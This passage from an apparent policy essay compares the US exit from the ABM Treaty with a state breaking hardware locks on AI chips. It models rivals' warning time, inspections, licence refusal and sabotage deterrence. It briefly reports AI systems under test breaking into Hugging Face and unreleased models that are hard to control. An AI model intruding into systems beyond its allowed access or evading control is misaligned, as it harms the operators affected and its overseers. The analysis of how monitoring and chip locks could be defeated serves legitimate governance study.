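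He may also have held the tests back because cancelling them supported his case that the treaty was obstructing missile defence. Biden and Senator Carl Levin replied that the treaty did not prevent any test the programme needed at that stage. The Carnegie Endowment (2001) noted that missile defence officials had told the Senate in June that no test planned for the next year would violate the treaty.

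The administration also had to defend its plans in public, because it wanted $8.3 billion from Congress for missile defence in 2002. Levin, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, complained in PBS's *Testing the anti ballistic missile treaty* that he had heard three different accounts in three weeks of whether those plans conflicted with the treaty. To keep a programme of that size secret, the administration would have needed legislators who opposed it to stay silent.

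Washington also expected leaving to have few consequences. Russia was building fewer than ten new long-range missiles a year, and its arsenal was shrinking for lack of money. Putin had supported the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and wanted closer relations. The case resembles the formal argument that a strong enough leader will break its promise openly, except that Russia could still have destroyed the United States. The United States could leave with few consequences because Russia did not feel threatened enough to punish it.

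### A mild protest, then new weapons

Earlier in 2001, Russian officials had warned that an American withdrawal could lead to the collapse of more than 30 other agreements. When the United States announced its withdrawal, Putin called the decision "mistaken" but said that it did not threaten Russia, which had long been able to overcome a missile defence. Two weeks before the announcement, the UN General Assembly had voted 82 to 5, with 62 abstentions, to support preserving the treaty. Yet China and America's allies said little after the announcement. A European diplomat attributed the allies' calm to "resignation".

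On 14 June 2002, the day after the United States left the ABM Treaty, Russia made its one formal reprisal by declaring itself no longer bound by START II. That treaty would have limited each side to 3,500 deployed strategic warheads and banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead. Boese (2002) explains in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II* that the step was mostly symbolic. START II had never come into force, and Bush and Putin had just signed a new treaty with a lower limit of 2,200 warheads. But Russia could now keep some of its old multiple-warhead missiles for longer, which made its forces cheaper to maintain.

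A more serious consequence may have come much later. On 1 March 2018 Putin presented new strategic weapons, including a heavy missile called Sarmat, an undersea drone, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a hypersonic glider that can change course in flight. He said Russia was creating them "in response to the unilateral withdrawal" and the American defences that followed it, in a passage reprinted in Acts Online's *Russia to the US* (2018). According to Brookings' *Putin on the nukes*, four of the nuclear systems he described fell outside the existing arms treaties.

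Supporters of the exit dispute the link between missile defence and arms races. Wolfowitz had predicted that Russia would have no reason to spend scarce money on overcoming defences that were not aimed at it. Ten years after the exit, an opinion piece in The Washington Times (2012) said that "the sky didn't fall". The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank, argues that the treaty itself had fed the arms race. It quotes an analyst who thought the treaty had let the Soviet Union spend more on offensive missiles by sparing it an expensive contest in defences, where the United States was ahead.

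The designs support at least part of Putin's account. His video showed Sarmat flying over the South Pole to avoid American defences, and an undersea drone would pass beneath them. But Russia needed a new heavy missile anyway, because its old SS-18s were nearing the end of their service lives and the factory that had made them was in Ukraine. Putin was also speaking 17 days before a presidential election, which gave him good reason to present the weapons as a response to an American wrong. It was also uncertain whether Russia would field all six systems in the speech. In *Russia's Invincible Weapons*, Cooper ranked them by how likely they were to enter service. The US withdrawal probably influenced the kinds of weapons Russia developed, but nobody can say how many it would have built if the treaty had survived.

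Even if Putin's account is entirely right, the weapons became public almost 16 years after the withdrawal and nine years after Bush left office. A penalty that comes so late is unlikely to deter the government that makes the decision.

### Six months' notice and years of construction

The treaty guaranteed Russia six months' warning, but Russia had far longer than that before an American defence could do it any harm.

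| Date | Event | Time after notice |
|---|---|---|
| 13 December 2001 | The United States gives notice | 0 |
| 13 June 2002 | The treaty ends | 6 months |
| 15 June 2002 | Officials break ground for missile silos at Fort Greely | 6 months |
| September 2004 | Target date for the first six silos | 33 months |
| 2011 to 2016 | End of the period in which Sergeyev expected no military problem for Russia | 10 to 15 years |

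The notice period accounted for six of the 33 months before the first silos were due, and only 3 to 5 per cent of the time Sergeyev thought Russia had. It may not have delayed the silos at all. According to *U.S. Withdraws From ABM Treaty; Global Response Muted* (Boese, 2002), preparatory work at Fort Greely began in 2001, and the site would have been legal under the treaty if the Pentagon had built it only for testing.

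The technology was also far from ready. The interceptor failed a test in December 2002 because of a faulty booster, and the Pentagon then cancelled the next two tests, as *ANTI-MISSILE TESTS OFF* (2003) reports. In an earlier test, the mock warhead had carried a transponder that transmitted its position to the interceptor. The day after the treaty ended, Sergei Ivanov, Russia's defence minister, had called the American defences "virtual" and seen no need for an immediate response.

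Russia gained a new arms treaty during the six-month notice period. The Bush administration had not seen its talks with Russia as the start of formal treaty negotiations, but Russia wanted a treaty, and Washington wanted to leave the ABM Treaty quietly. The two presidents signed the new treaty on 24 May 2002, three weeks before the ABM Treaty ended. Foreign Minister Igor Ivanov and others presented the continued negotiations as a success for Russian diplomacy.

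The six months' notice was long enough to negotiate a treaty but too short to rearm. If the United States could have built a working defence within three months of leaving, Russia would have had nine months from the notice to respond. At fewer than ten missiles a year, it could have added about seven in that time, compared with almost 100 in ten years. Russia could react mildly because the defences the treaty had forbidden were slow to build.

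### Lawful withdrawal and open breach

Other states can see both a lawful withdrawal and an open breach, and can tell who is responsible. A state that withdraws lawfully stays bound until its notice period ends, and it leaves by a route the other side accepted in advance. The other side therefore has time to prepare but no broken promise to punish. Russia could call the American decision a mistake but not a violation. An open breach gives other states better grounds for a penalty, but may give them no time to prepare one.

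An exit clause reduces the temptation to cheat because it offers a legal way out, but it also means that a state's promise binds it only until the notice period ends. The arms treaty of May 2002 allowed either side to leave on three months' notice, without citing any extraordinary event. If a leading AI state could end its restraint on similar terms, its rivals would have to work out what they could achieve in three months.

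The notice period is itself a promise, which a state in a hurry may break. Sergei Ivanov worried that other countries would follow the American example, asking "if one country does not abide, why should we?" North Korea cut its notice short when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty just over a year later, though it had its own reasons. A flexHEG's binding commitment would be harder to cut short, because the owner would have to defeat the hardware.

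The ABM case is good evidence that a strong state may choose to leave a treaty openly when leaving is legal and does it little harm. It is weaker evidence about a state on the verge of a decisive advantage. Wolfowitz told the Senate that the planned defences would have "virtually no effect on Russia's capabilities", and Russia's leaders agreed, at least about the next decade. If they had expected to be defenceless by the following summer, six months' notice would have encouraged them to attack first. A leading AI state whose rivals feared becoming defenceless that soon would have a strong reason to give no notice, or to hide what it was doing for as long as it could.

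## How much warning rivals would have if a leading state unlocked its AI chips

In the nuclear cases, other states had anything from a week to more than a decade to respond, depending on how long it took to extract plutonium, enrich uranium or build interceptors. Nobody can measure the response time for locked AI chips, because none exist yet. But a scenario with numbers, illustrative except for the few that come from named sources, can show which delays would matter most.

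### Chips altered by hand

Usable warning is the difference between two stretches of time, both counted from the moment the leading state frees its first chip:

usable warning = (unlock + advantage) − (see + attribute + decide + act)

The rivals' margin is the leading state's breakout time minus the time they take to start a response. If the margin is negative, the leading state has its advantage before the response begins.

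Suppose the leading state has a million locked chips and has promised not to train AI systems above a certain size. It decides to break the promise and assigns 2,000 technicians to unlock the chips. Each technician can unlock ten a day, so the work takes 50 days. The state then needs another 150 days of unrestricted work to gain a decisive advantage, which makes 200 days in all. Its rivals need 100 days to respond, with 20 to see the breach, 10 to attribute it, 50 to decide and 20 to act. They have 200 − 100 = 100 days of usable warning.

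The 50 days allowed for a decision are close to the seven and a half weeks that the IAEA's board took to refer North Korea to the Security Council. Detecting a breach would take 20 days on average if inspectors visited once a month without notice, so that the next visit came an average of 15 days after the breach began, and a laboratory needed five days to confirm their findings. By then the technicians would have altered 300,000 chips, so even a small random sample would almost certainly include some of them.

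Inspectors would find altered chips sooner if they took smaller, more frequent samples. If they checked 33 chips every day instead of about 1,000 once a month, they would have an 87 per cent chance of picking an altered chip by the end of the second day and 98 per cent by the end of the third. This would give rivals about 12 more days of warning for the same amount of work.

Rivals might also learn of the plan before the unlocking started. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to watch other states' AI researchers for sudden changes in behaviour, and to look for front companies and unexplained buildings. A state would find it hard to secretly recruit and train 2,000 people to unlock the chips.

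But the leading state may not need its whole fleet. If a tenth of it, or 100,000 chips, were enough for the training run it wanted, technicians could unlock them in five days, and the warning would fall from 100 days to 55. A tenth could be enough against a rival with much less computing power. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, so a tenth of Colossus 2 would have more capacity than the entire Chinese site.

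Even a state that wanted to use every chip could start using the first ones while its technicians unlocked the rest. If its progress depended only on the number of unlocked chips, it would complete 25 days' worth of work during the 50 days of unlocking, and its rivals would have 75 days of warning instead of 100.

### A flaw that frees them all in hours

Now suppose the leading state has found a software flaw that lets it open every lock within hours. It needs no technicians to do this, and the breach is harder to spot and easier to deny. Suppose also that rivals take 60 days to detect the breach and another 40 to attribute it.

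| Days needed to | By hand, whole fleet | By hand, a tenth | Software flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock enough chips | 50 | 5 | 0 |
| Gain a decisive advantage | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| See the breach | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Attribute it | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Decide | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Act | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| **Usable warning** | **100** | **55** | **−20** |

If the leading state uses the flaw to unlock its chips, rivals have 120 fewer days of warning than if technicians alter the whole fleet. They lose 50 days because the unlocking is instant, 40 because they take longer to detect the breach and 30 because they take longer to attribute it. If power meters outside the chips revealed the breach as quickly as inspectors find opened enclosures, rivals would have 20 days of warning, even though the locks would not have delayed the leading state.

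Identifying who caused a breach can take longer than detecting it. In July 2026, AI systems that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. A government trying to hide its role in a breach could presumably avoid being identified for much longer.

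### Which delay matters most

The next table shows how many days of warning rivals would have if one term were halved or doubled and the others stayed the same. The starting values are 100 days for chips altered by hand and −20 days for the software flaw.

| Term | By hand: half | By hand: twice | Flaw: half | Flaw: twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock | 75 | 150 | −20 | −20 |
| Gain an advantage | 25 | 250 | −95 | 130 |
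| See | 110 | 80 | 10 | −80 |
| Attribute | 105 | 90 | 0 | −60 |
| Decide | 125 | 50 | 5 | −70 |
| Act | 110 | 80 | −10 | −40 |

The time the leading state needs to turn unlocked chips into a decisive advantage matters most in both versions, and it is also the period that locks do least to lengthen. A stronger enclosure could double the 50 days needed to unlock the chips, but it would add no time if the state could unlock them through a software flaw.

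Of the factors that affect warning time, rivals have the most control over how long they take to decide. If they agreed on a response in advance and could confirm it in five days instead of 50, they would have 145 days of warning in the case where technicians alter the chips. In the software flaw case, they would have 25 days instead of being 20 days too late.

### How quickly free chips become an advantage

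One way to estimate the most important term is to treat a decisive advantage as a lead of a certain length, measured in months of progress at the rival's pace. A leading state that works several times as fast as its rival then needs

time = (lead needed − lead now) / (speed − 1)

where speed is the number of times faster it works. Suppose a lead of 24 months would be decisive, the leading state is nine months ahead when it breaks the locks, and it then works four times as fast as its rival. It gains three months of lead every month, so it covers the missing 15 in five months, which is the 150 days in the scenario.

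The nine-month estimate of the American lead in AI models comes from *AI*, a newsletter post by Parekh (2026), which says the lead was previously three to six months. Parekh is a commentator, and the estimate is rough. There is no agreed way to measure such a lead, and nobody knows whether a 24-month lead would be decisive.

The gap in hardware is wider and better documented. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, and smuggling it in would not close the gap soon. Epoch AI, the research group that published both estimates, calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much as China's own supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

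But a 25-to-one lead in hardware has so far come with a lead of only months in models. Parekh attributes this to Chinese companies using smuggled Nvidia chips, renting others in nearby countries and training their models on the outputs of American ones, until Washington and the American laboratories moved to block all three in November 2026. If he is right, the lead in models may now grow faster. It is still far from clear that more chips would make the leading state four times as fast as its rival.

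AI that does its own research could make it much faster than that. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. They point out that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into a year. Rendall and colleagues quote a similar forecast for technology in general, with a century's progress in ten years. The people closest to the work also think it is moving fast. By July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to back an international system for slowing AI down (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

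Rivals may also be wrong about the leading state's starting point. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than the ones they have released. An unreleased version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had tried to prove for more than 150 years. A rival that judged the American lead by public models alone would underestimate it. The next table compares leads of nine and 15 months when technicians alter the whole fleet by hand.

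| Speed relative to the rival | Days to an advantage from a 9-month lead | Usable warning | Days to an advantage from a 15-month lead | Usable warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 450 | 400 | 270 | 220 |
| 4 times | 150 | 100 | 90 | 40 |
| 10 times | 50 | 0 | 30 | −20 |

If a leading state moves four times as fast as its rival and has hidden six months of progress, the rival will have 40 days of warning instead of the 100 it expects. If the leading state moves ten times as fast, the rival will not have enough time for a response to work, even if it knows the true lead.

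The leading state might also need longer. Mills's sources say that the unreleased models are difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests, and a state can't safely overpower anyone with a system it doesn't control. The models had not yet surpassed people in virtually every field either. Making them safe enough to use might take months, though Hendrycks and colleagues fear that a state in a race would accept a more than 10 per cent risk of losing control.

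Rivals would have more warning if the state also had to build new weapons to gain a military advantage from AI, because they could watch its factories as well as its chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states could agree not to expand their forces massively, for example by building huge numbers of drones. But they are not sure that a state would need new weapons, because much better AI might give it an advantage through cyberattacks, superior strategy or very effective persuasion, with hardly any new equipment.

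### Whether a few hours could be enough

Aarne and Petrie thought in 2025 a few hours would probably be too short for a state to gain a decisive advantage. The AI Frontiers guest commentary *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives more weight to sudden leaps, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of a takeoff within "minutes, hours, or days".

The evidence from late 2026 still favours Aarne and Petrie. A state would have to work about 900 times as fast as its rival to extend its lead by 15 months in 12 hours, and nothing in the reports on unreleased models suggests such a speed.

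Rivals would have less warning if the state had already trained a powerful model in secret and the locks only prevented it from running the model on a large scale. It could then attack as soon as the chips were unlocked. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI-enabled cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, but they class this as "subnuclear" because the victim could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. So a few hours might be enough to do terrible damage, but probably not to make a nuclear power helpless.

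But in the scenario, rivals need 100 days to start responding if technicians alter the chips and 170 days if the state uses a software flaw. At ten times its rival's speed, a leading state using a software flaw would need only 50 days, so rivals could be too late even if Aarne and Petrie are right about hours.

### What rivals could do in the time they had

Refusing to renew licences would be the quickest response, because the key holders only have to stop signing, but it works only on chips that still check for signatures. Suppose licences last a month and the rivals stop signing on day 20, as soon as they see the breach. The last licences would expire on day 50, the same day the 2,000 technicians finish unlocking all one million chips. With only 200 technicians, the state would have unlocked 100,000 chips by then, and the other 900,000 would stop working. Licences therefore help most when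 the bypass is slow, and they help only if the key holders refuse to sign before their governments have finished deliberating. Week-long licences could help more. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the first versions of the chips' rules might last only a month, and that states might shorten later ones if AI began to change very quickly.

If the rivals' own chips also have locks, the rivals could unlock them and join the race, but they would first have to work out how, and they would have far fewer chips to unlock. Even if a rival raised its pace by half on the first day, a leading state working at four times the rival's original pace would still win, though it would need six months instead of five to gain its advantage.

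Sanctions would probably be too slow. Other countries could stop selling the leading state new chips and the machines that make them, but it would already have the million chips it needed for the next 200 days. The threat of sanctions might still influence whether the state unlocked its chips, especially if it doubted it would win.

An attack on the data centres could work within hours. Hendrycks and colleagues say that no one can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, and that an underground one would take three to five times as long to build. The attacker would have to expect retaliation, possibly with nuclear weapons.

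Rivals could also give in. Hendrycks and colleagues note that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States let both countries build their arsenals. But nuclear weapons did not allow either country to disarm the United States, whereas a rival that lets the leading state gain a decisive advantage in AI may never get another chance to object. The rival would at least do better to bargain early. Aarne and Petrie expect states behind in AI to use their military and economic leverage while they still have it.

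### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals would choose sabotage. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. In their account, no major power will let another gain complete dominance through AI, and AI projects are easy to damage. Any state that bids for dominance must therefore expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. They believe the great powers are already in this position, even without a treaty.

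The sabotage could escalate in steps. A state would begin by spying on a project, then secretly corrupt its training data or make its chips fail more often. Training runs often go wrong on their own, so the victim might not realise anyone had interfered. The next steps would be open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, then missiles, then threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make these steps clear in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They also want states to build data centres far from cities.

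Such a threat could provide a response to the alarm, which a tamper-evident lock alone does not. Aarne and Petrie describe a system in which each bloc can disable much of the others' AI computing by refusing licences, and call it a "less explosive" variant of MAIM. Refusing a licence does no physical damage, and the rival can reverse the refusal if the alarm turns out to be false.

Sabotage may only delay the breakout, though. A cyberattack that stopped the leading state's work for 30 days would add 30 days to the breakout, and the rivals would have to attack again within the next month. They would also need to find a way into the data centres beforehand, and the state with the best AI would probably have the best defences against hackers. Missiles would do more lasting damage, but the threat to use them is less believable.

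### Whether rivals can see what they are deterring

The AI Frontiers commentary accepts much of this argument but doubts that states can observe each other's progress well enough to know when to act. Chips and data centres are poor indicators of how close a country is to superintelligence, because better algorithms can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers with a strong model that had cost much less than its American counterparts. A breakthrough might also happen too quickly for spies to report it, or it might come from any of a dozen laboratories. Spying also raises tension, because a state that learns how far a rival has got may also learn how to catch up.

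Recent attempts to measure AI capacity from outside give the objection some support. Cottier and Bye used satellite images and public documents to work out that the Chinese site, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, can supply its AI equipment with up to 286 megawatts. So outsiders can learn a lot about a single known site. But Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, found that published estimates of China's total data centre capacity differed by a factor of 15. Their own count, based on more than 1,000 sites, came to over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States. By that measure the United States has less than two and a half times China's capacity, though the count covers all data centres, not only those for AI.

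Rendall and colleagues argue that AI makes the balance of power harder to judge. States can count each other's aircraft and missiles, but they can't count AI in the same way, and tests of what it can do are imprecise. Two states could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it would win a war.

One reply is that states don't have to rely on spying. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage gives rivals leverage to demand inspections, and that a state has good reason to accept them if they keep its ordinary data centres from being attacked by mistake. AI systems might eventually do the inspecting by reading the code and commands at a site and reporting only whether it was following the rules, without revealing its secrets. According to the commentary, however, such tools do not exist yet and may arrive too late.

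A later article from the same outlet, AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, relies on simpler methods. Inspectors would work alongside the staff of laboratories and data centres, question them, and have AI agents search company records for signs of a violation. The article compares an unapproved training run under these conditions to a plane trying to take off without air traffic control noticing. This seems plausible while the inspectors are there. A leading state could expel them, as North Korea did, but that would itself warn rivals.

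Locks also help because rivals can tell more easily whether a country has broken them than how close it is to superintelligence. Rivals only need to know whether the country's chips still work as agreed, whereas judging its progress would require understanding its algorithms, data and unreleased models. But Aarne and Petrie warn that a state with more chips could gain speed by using them for permitted work on better algorithms. In the scenario, if this work raised the leading state's speed from four times its rival's to ten times, the warning from a breach by hand would fall from 100 days to nothing.

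The objection may also apply less to China than to the United States. The commentary itself describes security at Western AI laboratories as "shockingly lax" and Chinese laboratories as probably much harder to infiltrate. If the United States is the leading state, China may therefore have more warning than the United States would have if their positions were reversed.

### False alarms and hasty attacks

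Even a good alarm will mostly be false if real breaches are rare. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance in any year that the leading state breaks its locks. The monitoring catches 95 per cent of real breaches, but in a year without one there is still a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm, perhaps from a careless repair or a faulty meter. When an alarm sounds, the chance that the breach is real is

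(0.02 × 0.95) / (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.10) ≈ 0.16

or about one in six.

A frightened rival might attack anyway. If the rival in the earlier example had no later chance to stop a breach, it would tolerate a risk of only 4 per cent, so it would start a war even over an alarm that was probably false.

A second check would usually prevent this. If it is as reliable as the first and independent of it, a clean result lowers the chance of a real breach from 16 per cent to 1 per cent, and the rival can stand down. A second alarm raises the chance to 65 per cent. If the check takes 30 days and technicians are altering the chips by hand, rivals still have 70 days of warning when it ends. If the breach uses a software flaw, the result comes 20 days too late, so rivals must either act on the first alarm or risk missing a real breach.

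Too little warning can be dangerous even when the leading state has kept its promise, because rivals who expected any alarm to come too late would have a reason to attack before there was one. The AI Frontiers commentary describes how each side might reason that the other will attack once it believes a breakthrough is near, and conclude that attacking first is safer. Rendall and colleagues add that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states "quick on the trigger" in a crisis.

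A response agreed in advance has a similar drawback. Rivals who decide in five days instead of 50 gain 45 days, but they lose the time in which they would have discovered a mistake. They could reduce this danger by making only the mild steps automatic. An alarm might stop new licences for large training runs and bring in more inspectors the same day, while sabotage or force would wait for a second check. An innocent leading state would then lose some computing time to a false alarm, which it could help end by letting the inspectors in.
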